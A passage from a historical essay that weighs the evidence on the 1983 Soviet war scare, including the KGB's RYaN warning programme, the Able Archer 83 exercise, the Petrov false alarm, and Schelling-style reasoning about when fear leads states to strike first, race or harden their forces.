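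The score did not indicate whether an attack was imminent. It would have been 45 whether or not NATO crews were arming their missiles. It counted as a warning only if one accepted the KGB analysts' premise that decisive superiority might tempt the United States to strike. A Soviet attack prompted by the score would therefore have been preventive, although the Board called it preemptive.

American analysts never saw the individual items of data behind these numbers, and censors have removed the names of the sources from the declassified report. The Board wrote that the most important information on the war scare arrived in the spring of 1987 and supported what Gordievsky had said, so the details of the model probably came from someone else. Colom Piella credits them to Gordievsky, but the passage he quotes from the Board does not name a source. CIA analysts at first said only that the model's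 existence was "likely". By 1988 an interagency estimate called the information on RYaN incomplete but reliable.

The most alarming claim in the Board's report, that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40, is also the least supported. Censors have removed the source's name, so readers cannot tell whether the claim came from a war planner or from someone repeating a rumour. The Board wrote that the model was apparently not tied to any military plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. The threshold could have existed without being a trigger for war. The Board also gave a milder account, in which a score below 40 would lead the KGB and the military to tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

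The Board tried to check whether a low score was plausible. American simulations suggested that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their wartime objectives required. These results indicate that Soviet planners had a real weakness to worry about, but they cannot confirm the score of 45, which also depended on economic and political data that the Americans did not have.

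### Why alarming reports multiplied

Gordievsky described RYaN as a vicious circle. Headquarters required officers abroad to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it", then became alarmed by their reports and demanded more.

The Board collected some examples from London. In March 1984 the residency read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for more than three years. That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The residency also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because its orders mentioned blood drives, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. KGB cables customarily did not give specific sources, so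 an official in Moscow could easily have taken a newspaper story for a spy's report.

None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed an attack was near, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers kept sending the reports anyway. An officer might be praised for forwarding minor news about blood donors, but arguing that the exercise was pointless meant questioning the judgement of the country's leader.

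The two-week rule could have weakened this circle. It required officers to write even when they had seen nothing, which would have given headquarters a steady supply of the reassuring evidence that most lists of indicators leave out. But London often failed to send its regular reports, despite repeated reminders from headquarters, so some of that evidence never reached Moscow.

All of these examples come from one residency, and most date from early 1984, after Able Archer. The orders that produced the circle were already in force in 1983, so it probably worked in much the same way then. But nobody has shown how many such reports reached the Politburo or whether its members believed them.

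The KGB seems to have noticed part of the problem. Shapkin told the East Germans that it had given its operational units general tasks drawn from the list of indicators rather than the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate. He also warned against being deceived by a large number of signs. Jones infers that Shapkin and Wolf feared a false warning could lead to a Soviet preemptive strike. They may have, but Wolf's note does not mention such a strike.

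In his 1997 memoirs, Wolf wrote that he had found these "war games a burdensome waste of time", but he had reasons to distance himself from the programme. Fischer points out that he did not mention the elaborate warning system his own service had built to match the Soviet one. Some of the doubts in the 1984 note came from the Soviet side. Jones quotes a remark that, in Soviet experience, computer projects risked never being put into practice, and interprets it as Wolf being snide about his allies. But in the note, the remark appears among Shapkin's suggestions to his hosts.

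### Was RYaN working in November 1983?

Colom Piella thinks RYaN was still in development when Able Archer took place. The historian Simon Miles, on whose work he draws, holds the same view. Colom Piella's best evidence is a statement Kryuchkov made during talks in October 1983. The KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators, but it had not settled how to choose or weight them, where to process them or who would be in charge. Kryuchkov said that no central decision had yet been taken. A Stasi general happened to circulate a summary of the talks on 7 November, the day Able Archer began. Victor Cherkashin, then the KGB's second-in-command in Washington, also said later that RYaN was not yet operating at the time. Colom Piella thinks it began to function in 1984 at the earliest and perhaps never worked fully, so it could hardly have reported an attack in November 1983.

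The Board and Jones see a much closer connection. The Board wrote that the Soviets depended heavily on the computer model during the war scare and, like Gordievsky, described a cycle in which fears and reports reinforced each other. Jones points out that Able Archer and the larger manoeuvres around it involved several things listed in the KGB's catalogue, including an airlift, protective suits and new procedures for sending orders to use nuclear weapons. He suggests that the KGB may have created its new division in 1984 because RYaN had raised false alarms the previous November.

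That last idea is a guess, and the match with the catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surviving catalogue is dated a year after the exercise. Its compilers could have added signs they first noticed during Able Archer. Fischer has become more cautious about the subject. He wrote that he and other commentators had been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of Gordievsky's telegrams. He also noted that Gordievsky was wrong to say that RYaN began to wind down in mid-1984, when the KGB was expanding it. Gordievsky had lost access to the cables by then.

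Colom Piella goes too far in the other direction. Kryuchkov's words are hard to dismiss as evidence that the system for selecting, weighting and processing indicators was unfinished. But the residencies did not need a finished system to carry out their orders, and they had been receiving RYaN instructions since at least 1982. According to Colom Piella himself, another telegram, sent two days before Able Archer, listed manoeuvres, alerts at bases and changes in communications among the signs of an attack. He suggests that the KGB may have sent the year's telegrams to gather data for testing its indicators. Even if it did, a report of an alert at an American base could have frightened the official who read it, even if no computer had processed it.

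The Board reported that the KGB was sending scores from its model of the balance of power to the Politburo every month, yet Kryuchkov said in October 1983 that the central decisions were still to come. Colom Piella suggests that there were two systems. One measured the correlation of forces and was already running, perhaps at the Defence Ministry. The other was meant to process RYaN's indicators, and the KGB was still designing it. The Board and Kryuchkov could then both be right, each about a different system, but Colom Piella admits that the East German files cannot confirm this. He also argues that RYaN started years after the model entered service, yet he dates the beginning of both to 1979. The argument works better with the Board's date for the model, the mid-1970s.

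In November 1983 the KGB probably had no working system that could combine the signs of a coming attack into a warning. But its officers were under orders to look for those signs, and their superiors wanted to hear about them. Even with the computer system unfinished, a few worried people reading telegrams could have raised a false alarm.

No RYaN report from that month has been found, but Jones found one on Able Archer 87, the same exercise four years later. According to that report, NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war and practised its nuclear consultations "in the context of the exercise".

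## Able Archer 83: what was seen, what was done, and what Soviet leaders believed

In NATO's scenario for Able Archer 83, war began in Yemen, and fighting there and in Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers. The Soviet Union took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then invaded West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO's outnumbered commanders tried to stop the invasion with nuclear strikes on Warsaw Pact capitals, and when that failed they launched a much larger nuclear attack. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes this scenario and argues that Soviet observers never mistook the exercise for a real attack.

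Able Archer was a command post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages about simulated forces. A British intelligence report from March 1984 listed several changes in the 1983 exercise, and the State Department's documentary history *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV* (2021) prints the list. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more of their messages down to subordinate units. Earlier exercises had begun with all forces already at General Alert. In 1983 the staffs first raised their forces to that level on paper, from normal readiness through a series of alert phases, so anyone listening could have heard what sounded like NATO preparing for war.

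*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes other features of the exercise, drawn from US Air Force and NATO papers. Commanders shifted from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones and consulted cells in Washington and London. Participants sometimes slipped and called B-52 bomber sorties nuclear "strikes". According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

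Jones and his co-editors also count the preceding airlift among the provocative features. They say 170 flights brought 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence, while other accounts give about 16,000 soldiers. But the airlift was part of Autumn Forge, the larger series of manoeuvres that Able Archer concluded, and its after-action report, which the National Security Archive obtained, does not mention Able Archer. *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a reply to Jones on the Archive's blog, Unredacted, criticises many writers for confusing the field exercises with the command post exercise. Soviet observers had some reason to confuse the two, since the deployments lasted until 15 November.

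### What the Warsaw Pact could see

The messages were probably the easiest part to detect. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, knew that the Soviets had a history of trying hard to intercept NATO's practice orders for releasing nuclear weapons. Even a listener who could not read the new messages might notice that they looked different. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a letter he wrote on retiring, Perroots (1989) recalled that the Soviet listening units sent out to cover Autumn Forge had not returned to barracks when it ended. He thought this was the only strange thing about the days before Able Archer.

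Radio silence would have hidden the airlift from these units, but not from people living near the airfields. The dummy warheads were visible only to someone with a view of the hangars at the right moment, and nobody has shown that a Soviet agent or satellite saw one. Perroots also mentions local tests at Ramstein, his own base, and elsewhere, in which crews simulated preparing combat aircraft. The British report was right to say that Able Archer remained entirely a command post exercise, but someone watching an airfield would not have known which exercise the activity belonged to.

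The Pact also had reassuring information. Miles describes an East German military overview which showed that the East Germans knew the exercise script in detail beforehand, including the chemical attack and NATO's five days of limited nuclear use. The overview described the nuclear escalation as a training objective that did not reflect NATO's real assessment of the international situation. Heinz Hoffmann, the East German defence minister, told his party leader that the exercise would go much as in previous years. Rainer Rupp, the East German spy at NATO headquarters, has said that he reported no preparations for an attack.

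General Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff later said that the Soviet military listened to the hourly signal NATO used to check its nuclear release circuits, and believed it would recognise a real release order. If he was right, the Soviets had a far better indicator than lit windows or blood drives. But a real order would have come very late, perhaps minutes before the missiles, and NATO had just changed its message formats.

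### What Soviet forces did

The sources disagree about when Able Archer began. The Board gives 7 to 11 November, the British report gives 2 to 11 November, and Perroots remembered it starting on the morning of the 3rd. According to *Unredacted*, the exercise began on the 2nd, the imaginary war on the 4th and the practice of nuclear release on the 7th, which reconciles most of these dates.

| 1983 | NATO | Soviet and allied forces |
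|---|---|---|
| 20 October | | Military preparations begin, according to the Board |
| 1 November | | Listening units of four Pact countries turn to the exercise |
| 2 November | Exercise begins (British report) | Fighter-bomber units in East Germany go on alert |
| 3 November | Exercise begins (Perroots) | |
| 4 November | Imaginary war begins | Air units stop flying, except for reconnaissance |
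| 7 November | Exercise begins (Board); nuclear release phase begins (*Unredacted*) | Revolution holiday |
| 8 or 9 November | | KGB headquarters asks its officers about alerts at US bases |
| 11 November | Exercise ends | Alert ends |

Whichever of these dates is correct, the Soviet alert in East Germany began before Soviet analysts could have studied much of the exercise. The Board thought the Soviets expected the exercise sometime between 3 and 11 November. They apparently planned the alert in advance for those dates, rather than ordering it in response to something alarming in the exercise. This looks like a policy of treating a large NATO exercise as possible cover for an attack.

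The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the Soviet reaction unparalleled in scale. The Soviets had responded to earlier Able Archer exercises by collecting extra intelligence and raising readiness at a few garrisons. This time they flew more than 36 intelligence missions over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents seas, probably to see whether American naval forces were moving forward. Elements of at least two air armies based close to NATO went on alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to delivery units. Aircraft stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock with priority targets assigned. About a third of a group of Soviet air force units took similar measures, but censors have removed the words identifying the group, along with most of the details of the preparations from 20 October.

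From 4 to 10 November the Soviets suspended all flights except intelligence missions. The Board thought the Soviets probably wanted as many aircraft as possible available for combat. American analysts did not notice the stand-down at first because it overlapped with a weekend and the Revolution anniversary holiday, when they expected little flying.

According to Perroots's letter, the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders on the evening of 2 November to arm one squadron in every regiment. If the order applied throughout the force, at least 108 aircraft were on alert, with instructions to "destroy first-line enemy targets". The aircraft were supposed to carry jamming pods, but a squadron at Neuruppin asked permission to leave them off because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading a combination of weapons it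 had never loaded before, which suggested that the weapons were meant for war.

### Perroots does nothing

Perroots read about the East German alert on 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait because there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture".

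Perroots did not yet know that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also been on alert, as a report of 2 December later stated. According to the report, the chief of the Soviet air forces had ordered the alert, and its measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots also did not know that the pause in flying was deliberate. American satellites photographed fully armed fighters at an East German base on about 9 November, a week after the alert began. He later wrote that if he had known all this he was "uncertain what advice I would have given".

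His advice mattered because an exercise on paper did not require arming real American aircraft at their bases. Soviet analysts might have explained away the messages and the airlift as training, but they would have found the arming of aircraft much harder to dismiss. Perroots also reported, citing Gordievsky, that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from a NATO alert phase called State Orange, which NATO was simulating when Minter asked his question.

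Jones and his co-editors suggest that Perroots's restraint may have ended the war scare, but that seems to give it too much credit. The Soviets were still taking unusual precautions in 1984, when they held army trucks back from helping with the harvest, apparently for the first time since the Second World War. His restraint is better evidence of how an exchange of alerts might have started but did not.

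Outsiders knew little of this until the State Department printed the letter in a volume in 2021. The National Security Archive (2025) reported that the department reissued the volume in 2025 without the 15-page appendix that contained the letter. A court had upheld the CIA's refusal to release an original copy.

### Did some units take unusual precautions?

People who argue about whether the war scare was real often defend different claims. One is that some Soviet units took unusual precautions during Able Archer. Another is that some commanders feared the exercise was a ruse. The most dramatic is that Soviet leaders came close to striking first.

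There is good evidence that the Soviet military took precautions. Even the US intelligence estimate of May 1984, which denied that Soviet leaders feared an attack, said that the air units had gone on high alert "with readying of nuclear strike forces" (quoted in Unredacted's *War Scare*, 2013). The State Department's editors concluded that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently to Able Archer 83 than to earlier exercises.

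Miles accepts that there was an alert but doubts that it meant much. He points out that Perroots's letter does not prove that the aircraft carried live nuclear weapons, and he is right about the Neuruppin squadron, since weapons for war can be conventional. But he writes that the analysts' opinion concerned aircraft with jamming pods, when they actually drew their inference from a squadron leaving the pods off. He also says that Perroots changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky's revelations, not because of new information about Soviet actions. According to the letter, though, the December report about Poland had already made the picture "much more ominous", and Perroots spent the following six months raising the matter with anyone cleared to hear it.

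A better objection is that the Soviets may have been training. An American intelligence report from November 1983, also printed by the State Department, noted that Soviet fighter units in East Germany had gone on alert before, for NATO exercises and for Soviet holidays. This alert was unusual because it was broader and included strike aircraft. Because it seemed to be confined mainly to air units, the report concluded that the Soviets were using the NATO exercise to practise their own readiness.

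Some of the Board's evidence supports this explanation. In October the 4th Air Army had received orders to arm its nuclear aircraft faster, taking no more than 25 minutes to load one weapon and 40 minutes to load two. It apparently practised the new procedures during an inspection by Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff. It might well have used the next NATO exercise to practise meeting the new time limits.

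But the Board noted that parts of the Soviet alert in November resembled activity previously seen only in crises. The alert was itself an ambiguous preparation. Rehearsal and precaution are hard to tell apart from outside, since crews fetch the weapons, load them and wait by the aircraft in both cases, and the crews themselves may not have known which they were doing.

### Did some commanders fear a ruse?

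The Board offered a plausible reason for Soviet commanders to fear an attack. When the Warsaw Pact practised against a surprise attack, its scenarios always had NATO attack from a large training manoeuvre, before reaching full readiness. Soviet plans for a preemptive attack on NATO had long included the same ruse. Soviet officers may have assumed that NATO would act as they would, much as RYaN's compilers seem to have assumed about the slaughter of cattle.

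In February 1984 a Soviet officer, Colonel Levadov, reviewed NATO's exercises of the previous year in *Military Thought*, a confidential General Staff journal. He wrote that they were so close to real combat that it was difficult to distinguish training from preparations for large-scale aggression. On 11 November 1983, the day the alert ended, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares". The Board thought he might have been referring to an attack under cover of an exercise, but the remark may also have been routine.

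Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer in London who was working for the British, gave the best-known testimony. He said Moscow sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. The Board described it as a circular ordering officers in western Europe to report on the alert and check for signs of an impending nuclear attack. Soviet military intelligence sent similar messages. Gordievsky concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to nuclear war might have begun. The local tests that Perroots mentions may explain why somebody thought the bases were on alert, but nobody has established this.

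Gordievsky reported the telegram but inferred the fear behind it. Headquarters might have sent much the same order just to get information about a NATO exercise, especially under RYaN. He never believed in the threat, and he told his debriefers in 1985 that the whole business might have been an internal political ploy. Miles quotes him as saying later that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

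Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert, so Gordievsky's account of the telegram and the American reports on the aircraft came from separate sources. This makes it more likely that something unusual happened that week. It is much weaker evidence that anyone feared an attack, because the same exercise could have prompted both the telegram and the alert.

The secrecy of the alert is stronger evidence. The Board found that the Soviets had ordered many of the November measures to be carried out secretly, to avoid detection by US intelligence. Much of the Soviet alarm was propaganda, as Reagan's officials often said, meant to frighten western Europe out of accepting the new American missiles. Miles quotes a Kremlin adviser, Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, as admitting that "we scared our own people". But a stand-down that went unnoticed for a week is unlikely to have been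 meant to intimidate anyone. The Board saw only two explanations for the secrecy. Either the Soviets were preparing a surprise attack, or they wanted some ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. It should also have considered a secret training alert, since armies conceal their training from each other too.

Miles has collected testimony from several Soviet officers as evidence against a war scare. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered a time of great tension but denied that there had ever been a "war scare". General Viktor Esin of the missile forces said that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. An admiral called Able Archer typical. After many questions about the exercise, a general in military intelligence said he could not understand why the interviewer was so interested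 in it.

These men had reasons to deny being afraid, since few generals would want to admit that they had mistaken an exercise for an attack, or that their forces had armed nuclear aircraft in response. They were also speaking years later. But they served in different parts of the Soviet military, and it would be odd if all of them had forgotten or concealed a week in which they expected a nuclear war.

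Their denials are easier to reconcile with the alert if we distinguish what commanders believed from the precautions they took. Danilevich said nobody believed there was a real likelihood of a strike. A commander could have agreed with him and still armed a squadron because he could not rule out a ruse.

The East German documents do not settle what Soviet leaders believed. The script shows what NATO had told its staffs to rehearse, but an attack disguised as an exercise would have a script too. Egypt followed its usual autumn routine in 1973 until it attacked. Rupp's reports would have been more reassuring because, as a spy at NATO headquarters, he had some chance of noticing preparations that were not in the script. The East Germans also did not order the Soviet alert, and the Russian records that might explain it are mostly closed.

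In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) agrees with Miles, whose article he is reviewing, that historians have relied too much on American files to explain what people in Moscow thought. He warns that even assessments as senior as the Board's may be wrong. That is fair, but files from East Berlin and Prague have a similar but smaller weakness. The most likely reading of the evidence is that some Soviet commanders guarded against a ruse, though how many of them expected one is unknown. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried", but it admitted that it was difficult to gauge how worried they were.

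### Did the leadership come close to striking first?

*Former Australian Deputy Secretary of Defence on Able Archer 83* (Unredacted, 2013) quotes Paul Dibb, a former Australian defence official, as writing that in November 1983 the world "stood on the edge of the nuclear abyss". Researchers have found no direct evidence for this, either in discussions among Soviet leaders about striking first or in orders that made sense only if they were about to. No record has surfaced of the Politburo discussing Able Archer at all. The lack of records proves little, because the archives are largely closed and Andropov was so ill that he might have made decisions from his sickbed with very few people present.

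Torigian names several historians, including Mark Kramer and Gordon Barrass, who have used archives and interviews to argue that the Soviets never believed an attack was imminent and never considered attacking first. The May 1984 estimate had reached a similar conclusion from the pattern of the alert. According to the estimate, Moscow "clearly revealed" that it did not think a NATO attack was possible at the time by raising the readiness of only selected air units. An army expecting a nuclear war would also have dispersed its troops, called up reservists and moved supplies, and American intelligence saw no such preparations on a large scale.

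The Board replied that the Soviets had become better at concealing mobilisation and might have chosen a limited alert to avoid provoking NATO. It could have added that missiles in silos were always close to ready, so a leadership preparing to launch them would have needed to do little that a satellite could photograph. Both points weaken the estimate's argument, but they are not evidence that the leadership was preparing to launch anything.

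On the dates in the table, the alert lasted through the nuclear release phase and ended on the last day of the exercise. If it had ended just as NATO began to simulate nuclear use, it would be hard to believe that anyone feared the simulation. A nervous command might have kept the alert going that long, but so might one that had scheduled its own training to match NATO's.

Some of the people most worried by the episode were cautious in judging how close it had come to war. Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close war had been, "or even if that was a possibility at all". The Board said the United States "may have" placed relations on a hair trigger, and that the situation could have been extremely dangerous if the Soviets had misread American actions as preparations for a real attack. The State Department's editors wrote that the reason for the Soviet response "remains unclear".

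The danger could be serious even if it depended on further mistakes. A CIA report that the National Security Archive published in 2025 described Soviet nuclear doctrine as having "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". It said the Pershing II gave the Soviets a further incentive to strike first once they judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. If Minter had armed his aircraft, and Soviet officers had reported it to the General Secretary, who had kidney failure and would have had a few minutes to decide, the doctrine would have favoured launching. Each step is conceivable, but no evidence shows that the Soviets came near to a launch.

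Torigian asks how volatile the situation was in 1983 and how likely Able Archer was to set off a war. He doubts that the exercise was much of a test, because the Warsaw Pact knew it well. The fact that it ended without incident therefore does not show that the superpowers would have survived a less familiar shock.

### The alarm of 26 September

On 26 September 1983, before Able Archer and less than four weeks after the shooting down of the Korean airliner, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false. He later said that the system showed five missiles, and that he reasoned nobody would start a nuclear war with so few, because an attacker would need hundreds of warheads to destroy the forces that could strike back. He thought an equipment fault was more likely.

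People who think the autumn of 1983 was very dangerous cite Petrov because a warning system had reported a nuclear attack and one man had to make the first judgement about whether it was real. A more frightened officer, or one who followed his instructions more literally, might have passed the report up as genuine. If a similar fault had occurred six weeks later, when aircraft were armed in East Germany and Moscow was sending urgent telegrams, his superiors might have found such a report easier to believe.

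Sceptics too can cite this Soviet officer, who saw evidence of an actual attack at one of the worst moments in US–Soviet relations and did not adopt the worst-case reading. That evidence was far more alarming than a change in NATO's message formats. Torigian notes that the details remain controversial, but thinks the Soviets may have been reluctant to believe their warning systems because they had concluded, on political grounds, that a nuclear attack was unlikely. If so, he finds the incident more revealing than Able Archer.

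The Petrov case tests the danger more directly, because the evidence he faced would have justified launching if it had been true. But he was judging a satellite system whose faults he knew something about. His scepticism is weaker evidence of how a politician would have read an American alert reported by the KGB, and one officer's good sense on one night cannot show how another officer would have behaved.

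### How the Americans read the Soviet alert

American analysts gave too little weight to the Soviet reaction to the exercise, which some Soviet officers may have taken too seriously. The analysts saw parts of an alert that were consistent with either fear or routine, and concluded that it was routine. In their estimates of May and August 1984, they stated that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

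That may have been correct. If Miles is right, the analysts understood the leadership better than the Board did. But they had little basis for being so sure. The May estimate admitted uncertainty about how Soviet leaders saw the United States and how the Politburo made decisions. It also said that the analysts had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets might have assessed recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text, it allowed that the alarm might reflect a genuine worry about an attack.

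The Board criticised analysts for apparently assuming that a Soviet unit's readiness had not changed when they had no information about it. The analysts then treated the small number of units known to be on alert as evidence that Moscow was calm. But the air units in Poland had been on alert throughout the exercise, and the Americans did not learn the extent of that alert until weeks later, so a lack of reports was poor evidence of a lack of activity. The estimate also did not describe what the Soviets would have done if they had been afraid, which made it difficult to recognise fear in their actions.

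The British had tried to warn the Americans. In March 1984 Britain's ambassador raised the matter with a senior diplomat at the State Department, but an official there had already given the diplomat a sceptical briefing designed, in the official's words, to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the British only wanted Reagan to tone down his speeches and delay the missiles. According to Jones and his co-editors, the version of the May estimate sent to the NATO allies left out Able Archer.

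In June the director of the CIA, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum that took Soviet fear more seriously. It argued that Soviet preparations had imposed heavier burdens than propaganda would. The Soviet Union had delayed troop rotations, called up more reservists and switched factories from tractors to tanks, which left soldiers and consumers discontented. This was a good reason to doubt that the Soviets were only pretending to be afraid, though it did not show that they expected an attack that year, since a state that fears falling behind will also spend money on its forces.

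Reagan called the events "really scary". His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered him as less impressed. According to McFarlane's recollection, in a 1988 memorandum printed by the State Department, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways the United States could not let bother it or faking fear to influence American policy. Miles relies on McFarlane's account. But in his diary for 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, although it does not mention the exercise and the State Department's editors could not establish what prompted the entry.

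McFarlane had found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea of such a strike was preposterous. He also wondered why, if they were afraid, they had not said so through diplomatic channels. The Board answered this reasonable question only in part, by pointing out that the Kremlin had turned away a personal emissary from Reagan some months before.

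Perroots's experience fits poorly with the idea that a partial view is the most dangerous kind. He knew that the Soviets were arming aircraft in East Germany, but not how far the alert extended or what it was for, and he advised waiting. The reports that reached him later were more frightening, and he was no longer sure he would have given the same advice if he had read them in time.

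## When fear of a rival leads to racing, hardening or striking first

Other officers who had the same reports as Perroots might have dispersed their own bombers, asked for more missiles or recommended an attack. A frightened government's choice among these depends partly on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The strike threshold

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival is about to attack, and it must either strike now or wait. Let C be the cost of striking when no attack was coming, including the war this would start. Let B be the loss the government avoids by striking first when an attack was coming. Striking has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it looks better than waiting when

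p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the *strike threshold*. A footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) gives an equivalent rule, which compares the odds of an attack with the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

If C is 100 and B is 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent. This could describe a country whose forces would mostly survive a first strike, so it gains little by striking first. If C is 100 and B is 900, as might be true of a country whose air force would be destroyed on the runway, the threshold is 10 per cent. In the earlier example, three independent warning signs gave a probability of 42 per cent, at which the first country should wait and the second should strike. If an officer reached that figure by counting one exercise three times, his mistake could lead the second country to start a war, but not the first.

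Forces that can survive a first strike therefore make mistakes less dangerous. If the second country moved enough of its weapons to submarines to cut B from 900 to 100, its threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Schelling argued that if both sides were confident their forces could survive, neither would be strongly tempted to strike first or have much need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. He concluded that a weapon that can kill people but cannot damage the other side's striking force is "profoundly defensive", while one that can destroy missiles and bombers tempts its owner to use it first. He thought a state might even gain by helping its rival guard against surprise. In his analogy, if two distrustful partners keep separate padlocks on their vault and one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

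If the American simulations of a surprise attack were right, Soviet leaders in 1983 had a lot to lose by waiting. But American submarines at sea would have survived a Soviet first strike and could have destroyed Soviet cities in reply, which made C enormous. It also limited B, because striking first could not have saved the cities even if NATO was about to attack. So the Politburo could have been badly frightened and still been far from its threshold for striking first.

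### Reciprocal fear

The rival is making the same calculation. Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking this.

Suppose Blue's forces are well protected and its threshold is 91 per cent, while Red's are exposed and its threshold is 10 per cent. Blue does not want to attack and sees almost no chance that Red will. Then a Blue exercise alarms Red, and Blue learns that Red now puts the chance of a Blue attack at 15 per cent. That is above Red's threshold, so Blue should expect Red to strike, which may push Blue's estimate of the chance of attack above its own threshold. Red can follow this reasoning too and has even more reason to hurry. Red's vulnerability now endangers both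 sides, because Blue's estimate of the danger depends on Red's threshold.

Schelling asked whether small fears on each side could gradually build each other up in this way, and found that they could not if the players were calm and knew each other's position. In his main example the threshold was 50 per cent, and each player had a known chance of attacking for no good reason. When that chance was 20 per cent on each side, both held back. When it was 80 per cent for one and 20 per cent for the other, both attacked. Worrying about the other's worries added nothing unless the known chance was already enough to make someone strike. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), notes that Robert Powell later went further, arguing that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries.

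Schelling restored the spiral by giving the players warning systems that make mistakes. Suppose a state strikes whenever its alarm goes off. If it acts on two of the three signs in the earlier table instead of waiting for all three, its weekly chance of attacking by mistake rises from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. Its rival then has good reason to be more afraid and may start acting on less evidence too, which gives the first state more to fear, even though neither has become more hostile. Both would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence, but Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither could check what evidence the other would accept in a crisis.

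### When a frightened state races

Jervis's two conditions, whether attack has the advantage and whether offensive steps look different from defensive ones, help explain why some frightened states buy weapons instead of using them. He considered the advantage of attack in terms of both money and timing. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offence, both sides are likely to build offensive forces and race. If existing forces do better by striking first than by absorbing an attack, B is large and a crisis may end in a preemptive attack.

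The second condition, whether offensive and defensive weapons differ, affects what each side believes about the other. If they differ, a state that builds only fortifications shows that it is not about to invade, and a state that plans to attack reveals this when it buys tanks. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted a heavy cruiser fleet 70 per cent the size of America's, and the Americans held out for 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the extra margin would make an attack on Japan possible, so American insistence on it looked like a wish to keep that option. But weapons often serve both purposes. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

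Some scholars doubt that an advantage for the attacker always makes war more likely. Fearon distinguishes several meanings of such an advantage. In one, a state is more likely to win when it attacks than when it defends, so fewer peaceful settlements will hold. None will hold if the improvement in its odds exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. For example, if a state would win 70 per cent of the time by attacking but only 40 per cent by defending, a settlement can hold only if those combined costs are at least 30 per cent of the stakes. In another, new weapons might make both total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely. A government that cares mainly about survival may then become more cautious. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model and historical examples to argue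 that a greater offensive advantage can, under certain conditions, lead to better outcomes.

Racing makes most sense to a government that thinks the danger is some years away and believes it can keep up. Britain answered the German fleet before 1914 by building more battleships. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, describes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a race against "supposed parallel efforts in Nazi Germany". The German project never came close to a bomb, so the worst-case reading was wrong. Acting on it did not start a war, but the American bomb gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own.

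The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. According to the same paper, the main reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. That may be part of the reason, but the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe, so C was high even without Soviet nuclear weapons.

By 1983 Ogarkov doubted that the Soviet Union could match the quality of American arms, which gave Soviet leaders less reason to think that racing would work. A state that doubts it can keep up can accept falling behind, protect what it has, or attack before the gap grows.

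### Hardening, and why it can look like preparation

*Hardening* means making forces or facilities harder to destroy or disable, by dispersal, protection or faster response. It reduces B, so it should make the side that hardens less inclined to strike first. But a state planning an attack also wants to survive the retaliation. A bunker for the cabinet is useful whether or not the state plans to attack, which is why the KGB told its officers in London to find out where British leaders would shelter.

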